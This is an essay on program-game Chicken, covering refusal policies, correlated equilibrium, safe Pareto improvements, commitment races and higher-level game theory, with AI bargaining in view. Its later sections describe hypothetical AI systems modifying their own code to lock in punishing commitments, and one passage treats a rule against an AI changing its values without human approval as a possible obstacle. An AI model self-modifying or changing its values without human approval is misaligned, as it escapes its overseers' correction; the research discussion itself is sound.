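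Oesterheld's ε-grounded Fair Bot needs no proofs. It cooperates with probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its action. If ε is two thirds, it goes straight against a firm program one third of the time, which looks like the same rule. But against an opponent that goes straight half the time, it goes straight only one time in six. Crashes are then rarer than they should be, and the opponent averages 2.17. Oesterheld's proof that two Fair Bots are in equilibrium, with ε as high as two thirds, was for the Prisoner's Dilemma and doesn't carry over to Chicken. If ε is small, an opponent can still gain this way, but only very little.

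### Who foresees the refusal

Refusing to reward commitment deters a player only if that player expects the refusal before submitting a program. The probability of refusal needed to deter the player therefore depends on how common the player thinks refusers are.

Suppose player 2 thinks that a share y of players submit refusers and the rest submit responders. By submitting a responder, player 2 gets 2 from everyone. By submitting the firm program, player 2 gets 3 unless a refuser goes straight, and so averages 3(1−ry). Standing firm is worse only when

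ry > (T−R) / (T−P),

or one third with the usual payoffs.

A refusal probability just above one third is therefore enough to deter player 2 only if player 2 is sure the other player is a refuser. If player 2 thinks half of all players are refusers, each refuser must refuse with a probability above two thirds. If player 2 thinks fewer than a third are refusers, even refusers who crash every time won't deter player 2.

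Milder refusal does have an advantage for the refuser. Let x again be the share of opponents who would stand firm whatever anyone else did, while the rest foresee the refusal and swerve. Always refusing beat always yielding only when x was below one half. Refusing one time in three is better than yielding when

2(1−x) + (2/3)x > 1,

which means that x is below three quarters. If nobody foresees the refusal, however, it deters nobody and simply costs the refuser a third of a point for every firm program it meets.

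### Different ideas of fairness

The rule also needs a value for F, and two refusers might choose different values. Player 1 might think both should swerve. Player 2 might think it deserves 2.5, perhaps because it needs to arrive sooner, and that it should therefore go straight half the time while player 1 always swerves.

To hold player 2 to an average payoff of 2, player 1 has to go straight a quarter of the time, and the two then crash in one meeting out of eight. Player 1 averages 1.5, the same as if it had accepted player 2's terms. Player 2 averages 2, so it gains nothing from its larger claim.

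If both players think they deserve 2.5 and the other deserves 1.5, their programs each go straight half the time. Each program thereby holds the other to 1.5. A quarter of their meetings end in a crash, whereas two programs that always stood firm would crash every time. Both players were trying to be fair, but they reach the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken.

Yudkowsky had earlier suggested a way to narrow such disagreements. Each side starts from the division it thinks fair and prepares a series of concessions. Each concession leaves both sides with less than the previous offer, so nobody gains by starting from an inflated claim. The two sides settle where their series meet, which wastes something, but less than a fight would.

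DiGiovanni, who also worked on the scheduling example, objects that an aggressive player may refuse to take part in such a procedure. If it expects the other side to back down without the procedure, it may worry that agreeing to it will encourage the other side to ask for more. The other side could promise not to, but it would have to make that promise believable.

### From one game to a general theory

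Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a race to commit first happens only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent that appears committed. An agent that follows his rule gives an opponent that commits first no more than a fair share, so the opponent has no reason to race.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, replied that Yudkowsky had described what he would do in one particular game. Dai didn't know how to generalise the reasoning into a decision theory, even an informal one. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck in about the same place. He thought it just as plausible that clever agents would all try to win the race, using whatever tricks they could find. Yudkowsky agreed there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve. He said he had meant to describe properties a solution should have, and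 didn't claim he could derive one from first principles.

The gap appears when the opponent isn't obviously a player. The forum post on Chicken advised treating a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other opponent, because players who respond to what the stone does and ignore what is inside it will attract fewer stones. Dai asked about a boulder rolling towards a car, where nobody thinks the driver should hold course a third of the time. The post's defenders answered that the driver should swerve for a natural boulder but not for one that somebody set rolling to make drivers swerve. This is sensible, but it requires the refuser to know where the opponent came from, and a firm program's source code doesn't reveal that.

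#### DiGiovanni's objections

DiGiovanni thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he objects to several arguments that make this seem assured. One is that everyone will regret a conflict afterwards. But as in the Scheduling Game, a player may still have reasonably judged beforehand that the chance of winning was worth the risk.

He also warns against drawing comfort from the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and need only a reliable way to reach it, which programs that read each other's code can provide. In Chicken, the players may want different outcomes, and better programs don't remove that disagreement.

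His main objection is to the assumption that a fair policy will make others behave. It would if nearly everyone adopted the same policy, or if other players chose theirs as the best response to it. But a refuser deliberately doesn't let the other player's commitment determine its own policy, because that would make it exploitable. An aggressive player can ignore the refuser's policy for the same reason. Neither then adjusts to the other, and some of their meetings end in a crash.

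DiGiovanni also doesn't think that intelligence alone would lead agents to the same policy. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they find most convincing. The best bargaining policy also depends on which opponents an agent expects, and agents with different histories may expect different opponents.

#### The defenders' answers

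One answer is that refusal works fairly well even when it fails to deter. A critic of Yudkowsky's approach pointed out that a rock with "$9" painted on it would get $9 from an agent that always accepts a bad offer when the alternative is worse. Defenders replied that an agent following the probabilistic rule gives such a rock less than $5 on average. Similarly, in Chicken, a firm program averages slightly less than 2 against a refuser, and the two crash about a third of the time. The refuser still gets less than it would by yielding, so this answer will satisfy only someone who expects the policy to influence other players.

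A more ambitious answer is that well-designed agents wouldn't commit blindly. In the forum thread *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, a participant blamed commitment races on "dysfunctional reasoning" that treats accurate information about other agents as a hazard. In the program game, however, such information can be a disadvantage, as it is for a responder that reads a firm program's code and gives way.

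Other arguments depend on which opponents a firm player is likely to meet. In the discussion between Yudkowsky and Dai, another participant argued that brinkmanship is worthwhile only when most opponents make the best of whatever situation they find. People have inherited and learned many defences against exploitation, such as norms of fairness, and AI systems may acquire similar ones. Against such opponents, an aggressive commitment leads to damaging fights and may unite others against whoever made it. With the usual payoffs, this amounts to claiming that ry is above one third. DiGiovanni agreed that there are reasons to expect aggressive commitments to be rare, and that fair demands are safer because a wider range of agents will accept them. But he doubted that these reasons were strong enough to eliminate the problem, since an aggressive player may have different expectations and may avoid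 learning anything that would correct them.

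## The case for agreement, before or after the clash

Two players who refuse to reward commitment can still crash if they disagree about what is fair. They might do better with a procedure that both accept. They could agree in advance to let a coin toss decide who yields, or each could write whatever program they like and add an instruction for replacing a crash with something better.

### A traffic light

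Suppose two cars meet at a junction where exactly one should go. The driver who goes gets 2 and the one who waits gets 1, but both get 0 if they both go or both wait. Without a shared signal, the equilibrium in which both drivers use the same strategy is for each to go with probability two thirds. Going then gives an expected 2 × 1/3 and waiting gives 1 × 2/3, so each driver averages two thirds of a point. If they instead let a fair coin that both can see decide who goes, each averages 1.5.

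A traffic light does the same job as the coin. In Chicken with the usual payoffs, suppose it shows green to one player and red to the other, with an equal chance of each getting the green. The player on red expects the other to go straight, so swerving gives 1 and going straight gives 0. That player therefore swerves, even if nobody punishes drivers for running a red light. The player on green expects the other to swerve, so goes straight and gets 3 instead of 2. Each player averages 2 and they never crash, whereas the mixed equilibrium gives each an average of 1.5.

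The mathematician Robert Aumann introduced the general idea, called correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A random device gives each player a recommendation, which may be private. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can expect to gain by disobeying while the other obeys, given what their own recommendation reveals about the other player's.

If a light always gives exactly one player the green, each player gets (T+S)/2 on average, which isn't always an improvement. With payoffs of 7, 6, 2 and 0, each gets an average of 4.5, compared with about 4.67 in the mixed equilibrium. A better device sometimes signals both players to swerve, without letting either know that it has. Suppose it draws one of three equally likely cards, "player 1 goes", "player 2 goes" and "neither goes", and shows each player only their own instruction. A player instructed to swerve then thinks the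 other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Swerving gives an average payoff of 4 and going straight gives 3.5, so the player obeys, and each player averages 5 overall.

Drawing the "neither goes" card half the time raises the average payoff to 5.25, the most any such device can achieve. If that card were drawn more often, a player told to swerve would go straight instead, because they would be confident enough that the other player would swerve.

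### Programs that use the same coin

If both programs can read the same public random number, they can use it as a coin flip to decide who swerves. Player 1's program goes straight when the number is odd and swerves when it is even, and player 2's program does the reverse. A player who switches to always going straight wins half the time and crashes half the time, which lowers that player's average from 2 to 1.5. Switching to always swerving also gives 1.5. Since both switches leave the player worse off, the arrangement holds even if neither program reads the other's code.

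Programs that read each other's code can enforce results that no traffic light could. Both players can submit a version of Tennenholtz's program that goes straight unless the other program's text matches its own. If the texts match, each program makes the move that the shared number assigns to its player. The players can then use the number to get any mixture of the four outcomes that gives each of them at least 1 on average. Without a shared number, Tennenholtz's theorem covers only mixtures that the players can produce by randomising separately. At the junction, two drivers who randomise separately and get equal averages can't get more than 0.75 each, even if they could commit to any probabilities. When the payoffs are 7, 6, 2 and 0, the programs don't need the number, because two matching programs can always swerve and get 6 each.

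Both players must still use the same coin. If their programs read two unrelated numbers, each goes straight half the time, which is the mixed equilibrium and gives them 1.5 each. They do worse if they read the same number but each program treats "odd" as its own turn to go straight. They then crash half the time and both swerve the other half, which gives them 1 each.

A convention could prevent these mistakes, since neither player cares which public number they use or what "odd" means. But both care how often they win. Suppose the number runs from 1 to 4, and each player thinks they deserve to win three times out of four. Player 1's program goes straight on 1, 2 and 3, and player 2's goes straight on 2, 3 and 4. They crash on 2 and 3, so each averages a payoff of 1. The players now disagree about the odds instead of who yields, and a player can insist on favourable odds as stubbornly as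 on going straight.

### Replacing the crash

The players may find it easier to agree on what to do if their programs clash. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Both would avoid the damage and expense of a war.

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome is efficient if no such improvement is possible. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced *safe* Pareto improvements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). They asked whether players who have representatives play a game for them could change the representatives' instructions so that every player would be at least as well off, however the representatives would have played.

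*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, which contains the scheduling example, applies this idea to programs that read each other's code. The player picks a default program, which can be any program they might have submitted anyway. They add a renegotiation function, which names a replacement for each possible outcome. The replacement must be at least as good for both players. The combined program works as follows:

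1. Check whether the other program also has a default and a renegotiation function. If it doesn't, run the default program on the other program's code and do what it says.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Look up the replacement that each player's function gives for that outcome.
4. If the two replacements are the same, play this player's part in it. If they differ, play this player's part in the default outcome.

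Suppose both defaults are firm programs, so they crash by default. If both functions replace a crash with both players swerving, each player gets 2. If each function replaces it with a win for its own side, the replacements differ and the programs still crash. If player 1's default is firm and player 2's is a responder, player 2 yields and player 1 wins. That outcome is already efficient, so no function can replace it.

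#### Why a player would add the function

If their defaults are held fixed, two players who renegotiate can't do worse than they would have done under those defaults. A player might still worry that some opponents would treat a program less well for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume players are certain that, if the two programs don't renegotiate, the other program will respond exactly as it would have to the default alone. On that assumption, they prove that adding a renegotiation function never lowers a player's expected payoff. They defend the assumption by saying it would be odd to treat two programs differently when they behave the same way towards you.

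In Chicken, however, a program that compares texts can do this by accident. Adding a renegotiation function changes the firm program's text, so the exception program no longer yields to it and the two crash. For the same reason, the matching program rejects a copy of itself that has such a function added.

A player can lose by renegotiating if the exception program is common enough. Suppose a player adds a function to a firm program that replaces a crash with both swerving. The program gains 2 against another program that stands firm by default and has the same function, which it meets with probability w. It loses 3 against the exception program, which it meets with probability e. Adding the function therefore helps only if 2w is greater than 3e.

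### Sets of acceptable outcomes

Even players who both want to avoid a crash may name different replacements for it. *Update for readers*, a plain-language account of the paper last revised in July 2026, points out that one of the two countries might accept only a lottery that reflects its chances in war, while the other accepts only equal odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the selection problem.

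DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce it by letting each program accept a whole set of replacements. If the two sets overlap, a selection rule that both programs share picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the default outcome stands.

The next table shows what happens in Chicken when the default outcome is a crash. The players can use shared randomness to produce any mixture of the four original outcomes, so they can divide the total of 4 in various ways or waste part of it.

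| Player 1 accepts anything that gives player 2 | Player 2 accepts anything that gives player 1 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at most 1 | at most 1 | 1, 1 |
| at most 1 | any payoff | 3, 1 |
| at most 1.5 | at most 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| at most 2 | at most 2 | 2, 2 |

Player 1 has the same set in the first two rows. With this set, player 1 wins when player 2 would accept anything and still avoids the crash when player 2 is equally demanding. A player who could name only one replacement would have to choose between these two aims.

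DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that players need not fight over which selection rule to use, because they can get the same result under any rule by narrowing their sets to the single outcome they would otherwise have reached. They compare agreeing on a rule to agreeing on a programming language.

#### Why the sets must depend on each other

A fixed set can force a player to give up a good result against one opponent in order to improve a bad result against another. Suppose player 1 accepts only mixtures of a crash and a win for player 1, so that player 1 always gets three times as much as player 2. Consider two possible opponents:

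- One accepts anything that gives player 1 at most 1. The best outcome in the overlap pays 1 to player 1 and a third of a point to player 2.
- The other accepts anything that gives player 1 at most 2. The best outcome in the overlap pays 2 to player 1 and two thirds to player 2.

If player 1 adds the outcome where both get a payoff of 1, its payoff against the first opponent does not fall. Against the second, there are now two efficient outcomes, and if the selection rule picks the new one, player 1's payoff drops from 2 to 1.

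Player 1 can avoid this by letting the set depend on the other player's renegotiation function. Player 1 adds outcomes that pay player 2 exactly 1 and pay player 1 at least 1 against the first opponent, or at least 2 against the second. Both players then get 1 in the first case, and player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1 in the second. Player 2 gains in both cases, and player 1 loses nothing.

### What the theorem guarantees

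The main theorem is that if both players extend their sets in this way, each gets at least their payoff in the efficient outcome they like least. In Chicken the efficient outcomes run from 3–1 through 2–2 to 1–3, so each player is guaranteed at least 1, the payoff for yielding while the other stands firm. The guaranteed payoff is S in every version of Chicken.

When two players' programs would otherwise crash and the players accept no common replacement, each player accepts more outcomes. Player 1 adds every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1 to the replacements they accept. Player 2 does the same with the roles reversed. The only outcome they both add gives each player 1, so the programs play it instead of crashing.

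Neither player has to trust the other to add outcomes safely. If player 2's set contains none of the outcomes that player 1 adds, nothing changes. If it contains some, the result is at least as good for player 1 as before. This guarantee requires a selection rule that never makes either player worse off when they add outcomes that both like at least as much as the current result.

In the Scheduling Game, the players get 1 each by meeting at slot 3. Chicken has no such outcome, so the players have to construct one. They could toss a shared coin, with both swerving on heads and both going straight on tails, so a "replaced" crash may still be a real crash half the time.

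DiGiovanni and colleagues need several assumptions for the theorem:

- The players know all the payoffs, can read each other's code exactly, and choose their programs independently.
- When adding outcomes to a set makes no difference to a player's expected payoff, the player adds them.
- Each player is certain that opponents who never renegotiate respond to a renegotiating program as they would to its default.
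- Each player is certain that, if they extend their set in this way, the other player's set will change only by gaining some of the same outcomes.

*Update for readers* notes that earlier results of this kind assumed that the players know which programs to expect from each other. The theorem doesn't make this assumption. That is an important advantage for Chicken, because players with accurate beliefs about each other's programs wouldn't both have submitted firm ones.

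#### Why there is no higher guarantee

Two players who can agree on 1 each may still fail to agree on 2 each. Suppose each thinks that, with probability c, the other will accept any outcome, and otherwise will accept only outcomes that give their opponent at most 1. A player who restricts what they accept in this way expects 3c + (1−c), or 1 + 2c. A player who accepts anything expects 2c + (1−c), or 1 + c, if the selection rule divides the payoff equally when both accept anything. Restricting is better whenever c is above zero, so both players do it and get 1 each.

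Renegotiating repeatedly doesn't fix this either. DiGiovanni and colleagues considered programs that renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds, with each round improving on the last result for both players. They proved that some beliefs still leave both players barely above the guaranteed payoff. If player 1 expects player 2 to concede nearly everything by the last round, player 1 does best by making only tiny concessions. When player 2 expects the same of player 1, both make tiny concessions and neither gets the large concession it expected.

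So 1 is the highest payoff that these assumptions can guarantee in Chicken, though many players would do better.

### What a softer crash does to the choice of program

The theorem takes a player's default program as given and shows that adding renegotiation doesn't hurt. But players who know that renegotiation will soften a crash may choose a different default. If every crash becomes 1 each, the payoffs to the player on the left are:

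| | Firm | Responder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm | 1 | 3 |
| Responder | 1 | 2 |

Against another firm default, a firm default now gets 1, the same as yielding. Against a responder, it still gets 3 instead of 2. If q is the chance that the other player's default is firm, a firm default averages 3 − 2q and a responder averages 2 − q. The firm default is ahead by 1 − q, so it is at least as good whatever the player believes about q. Before, it was better only when q was below one half.

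Suppose again that players in a population gradually switch to whichever of these two programs has the higher payoff. Let c be the payoff from a crash. If c is below 1, the share of firm defaults settles at 1/(2−c). If c is 1 or more, everyone ends up with a firm default.

| Payoff after a clash | Share of firm defaults | Average payoff | Meetings that clash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 1.5 | 25% |
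| 0.5 | 67% | 1.33 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 1.09 | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 1.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |

Raising the crash payoff from 0 to 1 lowers the average payoff from 1.5 to 1. Each clash does less damage, but clashes become so much more common that everyone is worse off. In this population, the guaranteed payoff of 1 is the worst possible replacement for the crash payoff. Renegotiation makes the players better off than before only if it raises the payoff after a clash above 1.5, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

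This is consistent with the claim that the improvement is safe, because "safe" compares two players who renegotiate with the same two players using the same defaults without renegotiating. The comparison doesn't account for the different defaults they might have chosen if nobody had expected to renegotiate. Insurers face a similar problem, which economists call moral hazard, when people with fire insurance become less careful with matches.

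The population would develop differently if some players used the matching program as their default. A softer crash makes it cheaper to refuse to yield as well as to stand firm. A matching program that clashes with a firm one now gets 1, no less than it would get by yielding, and the firm program also gets 1 instead of 3. Let f, s and m again be the shares of firm, responder and matching defaults. Their averages are:

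- firm default: f + 3s + m;
- responder: f + 2s + m;
- matching default: f + 3s + 2m.

Matching defaults therefore take over from any starting mixture that contains some of them, and everyone ends up with 2. Renegotiation also reduces the damage when two matching programs have different texts. If k is the chance of an exact match, a matching default averages 1 + k against an opponent who is certain to submit a version of it, which is more than the 1 a responder gets whenever k is above zero. Without renegotiation, k had to be above one half. Making the crash less harmful can encourage either aggression or principled refusal, depending on which programs people already have in mind.

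### The replies

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026) sets out plans for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies how to prevent the worst outcomes from advanced AI. DiGiovanni acknowledges that renegotiation can create a moral hazard, because players may start with higher demands if they expect it to limit the damage. Other players will foresee this and will agree to renegotiate only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands.

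One reply is that the fallback doesn't reward a player for clashing with an opponent who is certain to stand firm. In Chicken, the player gets 1 from the fallback and would also have got 1 by yielding. But most players aren't certain what they will face, and standing firm also offers a chance of 3 against a responder. The risk of getting 0 made this a gamble, and the fallback removes that risk.

DiGiovanni's later post, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, gives a second reply. It discusses programs that lower their demands whenever they would otherwise clash with the other program. An opponent who reads such a program has a reason to demand more. Renegotiation programs differ because they depart from their default only if the other program makes the same demands it would have made against the default alone. So an opponent who demands more on seeing the offer to renegotiate loses the offer.

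This deals with opponents who become more aggressive after reading the code. It doesn't deal with a player who chose a firm default before reading anything, having guessed that the other player would probably renegotiate. The agenda distinguishes two conditions that separate these cases:

- Participation independence: a player makes the same demands as if the other player hadn't agreed to renegotiate.
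- Foreknowledge independence: a player makes the same demands as if they had known beforehand that the other player wouldn't renegotiate.

Suppose a player thinks there is a 70% chance that the other player's default is firm. Without renegotiation, a firm program averages 0.9 and a responder averages 1.3, so the player submits a responder. If the player expects renegotiation to turn every crash into a payoff of 1 each, a firm default averages 1.6, so the player submits a program with that default instead. Participation independence holds because the two players choose their programs separately and the player fixed the default before either program read the other. Foreknowledge independence fails because the player would have submitted a responder had they known that the other player wouldn't renegotiate.

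The difference matters most to people who don't renegotiate. If a share n of players refuse to, and they are as likely as anyone else to stand firm, a firm default is better than a responder whenever q is below 1/(1+n). When n is 20%, that threshold is 83%. The player in the example therefore still stands firm, and any crash with a firm opponent from that 20% is final. Without renegotiation, the player would have yielded to that opponent.

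It isn't settled whether players should insist on the stricter condition, foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni says that participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough for the 2024 theorem. The exact argument for foreknowledge independence is less clear, DiGiovanni says, although some researchers consider it important. One reason to care about it is that every player in the population example satisfies participation independence, yet they all end up with less than they had before.

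#### A flaw in the offer

The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a problem with the assumption that nobody will punish a player for extending their set. The program in the theorem offers its fallback to anyone who uses the same general kind of program, however little that player is willing to accept, so the other player has less to lose by holding out.

In Chicken, suppose player 2 thinks there is a chance c that player 1 will accept anything, and that player 1 will otherwise insist on at least 2. Player 2 can get 2 for certain by proposing that both swerve. If failure to agree means a crash, holding out for a win yields 3c on average, which is better only when c is above two thirds. If player 1 has added the guaranteed fallback, holding out yields 3c + (1−c), which is better when c is above one half. The fallback makes player 2 more demanding, so player 1 can miss out on a payoff of 2.

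*Update for readers* accepts that the original argument is "pretty questionable" and suggests a repair. Player 1 would add the fallback only if player 2's set is no more restrictive than it would have been without the fallback. Player 2 then can't gain by holding out for more, because player 1 would leave the fallback out. The post calls this fix promising but not certain to work, and the agenda also lists it as something to confirm. Until someone proves a corrected version, the guarantee of 1 in Chicken depends on an assumption that a sensible opponent might have reason to violate.

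### What remains to be shown

One open question in the agenda is how much of the theorem holds under weaker assumptions. In the theorem, players commit simultaneously, but one player might be able to announce a commitment early and influence the other. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't depend on simultaneous commitment, but says this needs a more careful check.

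It is also unclear how much players will let their demands depend on each other's code. The argument against punishment assumes that a player can see exactly how the other would have behaved in other circumstances. A player who fears manipulation might prefer to check only something crude, such as whether the other program renegotiates at all, and could then be tougher on everyone who does.

Even players who want to use the fine detail must be able to verify it. Before offering a fallback, player 1 needs to know that player 2's default would have been just as demanding if player 1 had offered nothing. In a program game, player 1 can check this by reading player 2's code or running it on a different input. Checking may be much harder for real AI systems. The agenda suggests looking at surrogate goals, an older proposal. An agent gives its successor an extra goal that the agent doesn't otherwise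 care about, so that anyone making threats will aim them at that goal. Others might find it easier to check that the successor has this goal than to check how it would have bargained without it. But the agent may have to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitment, because an agent that has already set its demands may have done so expecting threats to target the surrogate goal and therefore do less harm.

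*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) proposes a broader model that drops five of the theorem's assumptions. Agents in it need not maximise expected payoffs, commit at the same time or choose a complete program all at once. They may gain new abilities over time, and they may be unable to verify how another agent would have behaved in other circumstances. DiGiovanni still considers the original theorem important but hasn't yet shown that its guarantee holds in the broader model. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists another 2026 post on why an agent might refuse to take part. It cites the selection problem, the incentive to demand more and the worry about signalling aggressiveness.

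The agenda's remaining concern is that people or AI systems might rule out renegotiation before anyone has answered these questions. They would do so if they hastily committed to going straight in every circumstance, even against an opponent who offers to renegotiate. A well-meant safety rule might have the same effect. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask. The Center plans to test whether current language models recommend commitments of this kind, and whether giving them material on safe Pareto improvements helps. In its experience so far, the models reason poorly about the subject even with plenty of background material.

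## Whether one program can commit before the other

The argument for yielding to a firm program assumes that the program is fixed whatever its opponent does, while the argument for refusing to yield assumes that the program's owner might have chosen differently after foreseeing a refusal. Which argument applies depends on which player's choice responds to the other's, so we need to know what committing "first" can mean when both players submit at the same moment.

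Which player commits first depends on what each learned or worked out about the other before choosing, not on when they wrote their programs. Player 1 is first in this sense, often called logical order, if player 2's choice depends on player 1's but player 1's doesn't depend on player 2's. If player 1 writes the firm program on Monday and tells nobody, player 2 has no more reason to yield when writing a program on Friday than if both had written on the same day.

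The logical order of commitments can even be the reverse of the order of moves. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees its move before making her own. Before moving, the predictor works out how she would respond to each move. If she would swerve on seeing it go straight, it goes straight. If she would go straight whatever it did, it swerves, and she wins despite moving second.

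In the program game, neither player sees the other's program before choosing, but each can still learn about the other by reasoning. If only player 2 works out what player 1 will submit, this is Nigel Howard's one-sided game, and player 1 wins by standing firm. If neither works out the other's choice, neither commits first, and both may submit programs that stand firm. If each insists on working out the other's choice before making its own, they may never finish.

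### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that agents in this position have a reason to commit before they have thought enough. The argument goes as follows:

1. Some agents choose only by expected consequences. They ignore how their options arose, including whether somebody arranged them in order to exploit the agent.
2. Such an agent gives way to any commitment it knows of, if giving way pays better than fighting and it has no reputation to protect.
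3. It will also exploit the same tendency in others, so it gains if they learn of its commitment before making their own.
4. It loses if it learns of their commitment first. It therefore wants to commit before learning about them.
5. The others have the same incentive. They all commit early, when they know little about each other, and some of their commitments turn out to be incompatible.

Kokotajlo describes these agents as both bullies and cowards. He compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. They would do better together by waiting, but each can gain by stopping just before the other does. In a commitment race, the agents' knowledge grows while they wait, as the pot does in the game.

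But staying ignorant isn't always worthwhile. Suppose the other player submits the firm program half the time and the responder the other half. With the usual payoffs, a player who doesn't investigate averages 1.5. A player who finds out which program it will face averages 2, getting 1 against the firm program and 3 against the responder. But if the other player foresees the investigation, it will always submit the firm program, and the investigator gets 1. If the chance of being foreseen is d, investigating averages 2 − d, which is worse than 1.5 only when d is above one half. The race therefore depends on opponents being able to tell, or guess, how much a player will find out.

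#### Two definitions of bullying

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AI systems, neither of them greedy, think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

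The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are standard rules for fair division. Nash's maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Chicken with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 is symmetric, so both solutions give each player 2.

Nash's solution and Kalai and Smorodinsky's can disagree when the sides differ. Suppose two agents must divide 12 hours of computer time, and every hour is equally valuable to whoever uses it. Agent A can use all 12 hours, but agent B can use at most 6. Nash's solution gives them 6 hours each, because that division maximizes the product of their hours. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A 8 hours and B 4, because A's largest possible gain is twice B's. If A follows Kalai and Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, they demand 8 and 6 hours, two more than there are, and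 each agent's demand is fair by its own rule but excessive by the other's. If they exchanged rules, they would demand 6 and 4 and leave two hours unused.

#### Would capable agents do this?

*The Commitment Races problem* considers several objections. One is that even a person can see the bad outcome coming, so a capable AI would surely make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early applies before the agent has become wise, and that even a wiser agent may make a mistake nobody has anticipated. Another objection is that an AI gullible enough to accept "commit now, before the others do" would accept so many similar arguments that it couldn't hurt anyone. Kokotajlo would welcome that but wouldn't count on it. He isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

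Costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people, but this may be weak evidence about AI systems because people can't bind themselves very firmly. *Precommitments* (2026) calls people "translucent", the philosopher David Gauthier's word, because others can guess their intentions better than chance but never with certainty. Even a constitution depends on people who may change their minds. An AI's commitment has to be somewhere in its software, which others may one day be able to inspect, and Kokotajlo points out that an AI could make a lifelong commitment by altering its code.

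Giving up the power to commit would also have a drawback. *Precommitments* illustrates this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment in which a traveller is stranded in a desert. A driver who is expert at reading faces offers a lift to the city for $1,000, payable on arrival. A traveller who always does whatever is best for them at the time wouldn't pay once safe, so the driver sees through the promise and leaves. A traveller who can make a binding promise survives. But the same ability lets both players in Chicken throw out their steering wheels.

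### Going one level higher

A player might try to commit first by thinking further ahead than the other. *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* (Diffractor, 2021) arranges the possibilities in a hierarchy, where each level takes into account more about how the other player decides.

| Level | What the player takes into account | Example in Chicken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Go straight |
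| 1 | The other's action | Do the opposite |
| 2 | The other's rule for reacting | Go straight, because the other will do the opposite |
| 3 | How the other picks an action against a reaction rule | Adopt the rule "always go straight", because the other will then swerve |
| 4 | How the other picks a reaction rule | Resolve to go straight against every rule, so that "always go straight" has nothing to gain |

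In symbols, let A₀ and B₀ be the two players' sets of actions. A level 1 strategy for player A is a function from B₀ to A₀. After that, each level is built from the two below it:

Aₙ₊₂ = functions from Bₙ₊₁ to Aₙ.

A level 2 strategy takes in the other player's reaction rule and returns an action, while a level 3 strategy takes in the other player's level 2 strategy and returns a reaction rule.

When one player is exactly one level above the other, the strategies resolve to a pair of actions. Level 2 against level 1 is Nigel Howard's one-sided game again, and the level 2 player wins by going straight. Level 3 can beat level 2 in the same way. The level 3 player sees that the level 2 player would give in to a rock on the accelerator and adopts a rule that behaves like the rock, so the level 2 player swerves. A level 4 player who won't give in to a rock can then beat a level 3 player who uses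 one only against players who would give in.

Players at the same level can crash. For example, two level 2 players who each treat the other as a best-responder both go straight. If both players instead follow the rule "find out the other's level, then go one higher", the calculation never ends. Capping the number of levels would stop it, but both players would end up at the same level again, the highest one allowed.

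Diffractor considered giving each player a strategy at two neighbouring levels. There are then two ways to unwind the game, and they can give different results. In Chicken, the winner is whichever player starts from their level 2 strategy while the other starts from level 1, so someone still has to decide which player is first.

An older idea, Vanessa Kosoy's "metathreat hierarchy", does allow the players to be equals. They keep revising their strategies in response to each other, with some randomness, and the method picks each outcome with probability equal to its long-run frequency. In a simple version for Chicken, both players repeatedly do the opposite of the other's last action, with a small chance of error each time. In the long run all four outcomes are equally common, exactly as in the mixed equilibrium, so the players do no better than they would there. Higher levels of the hierarchy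 can coordinate the players' actions as if both saw the same coin flip, though Diffractor noted that little is known about these levels.

*My take on higher-order game theory* (2021) describes the same levels more briefly and notes that beyond the second level, "Chicken turns into a commitment race". It anticipates a level 2 agent that exploits best-responders but reaches an efficient outcome with its own copies, both of which PrudentBot already does in Chicken.

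These levels don't measure intelligence. The firm program is at level 0, yet it wins against any level 1 player. Among the proof-based programs, too, the one with the stronger proof system won or lost depending on what the weaker one did by default.

### Agents that decide before they learn

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information. The usual illustration is a bet on a coin toss called counterfactual mugging. If the coin lands heads, you may pay $100 and get nothing back. If it lands tails, you receive $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Paying is a pure loss once the coin has landed heads, but an updateless agent still pays because, before the toss, being someone who pays is worth $450 on average.

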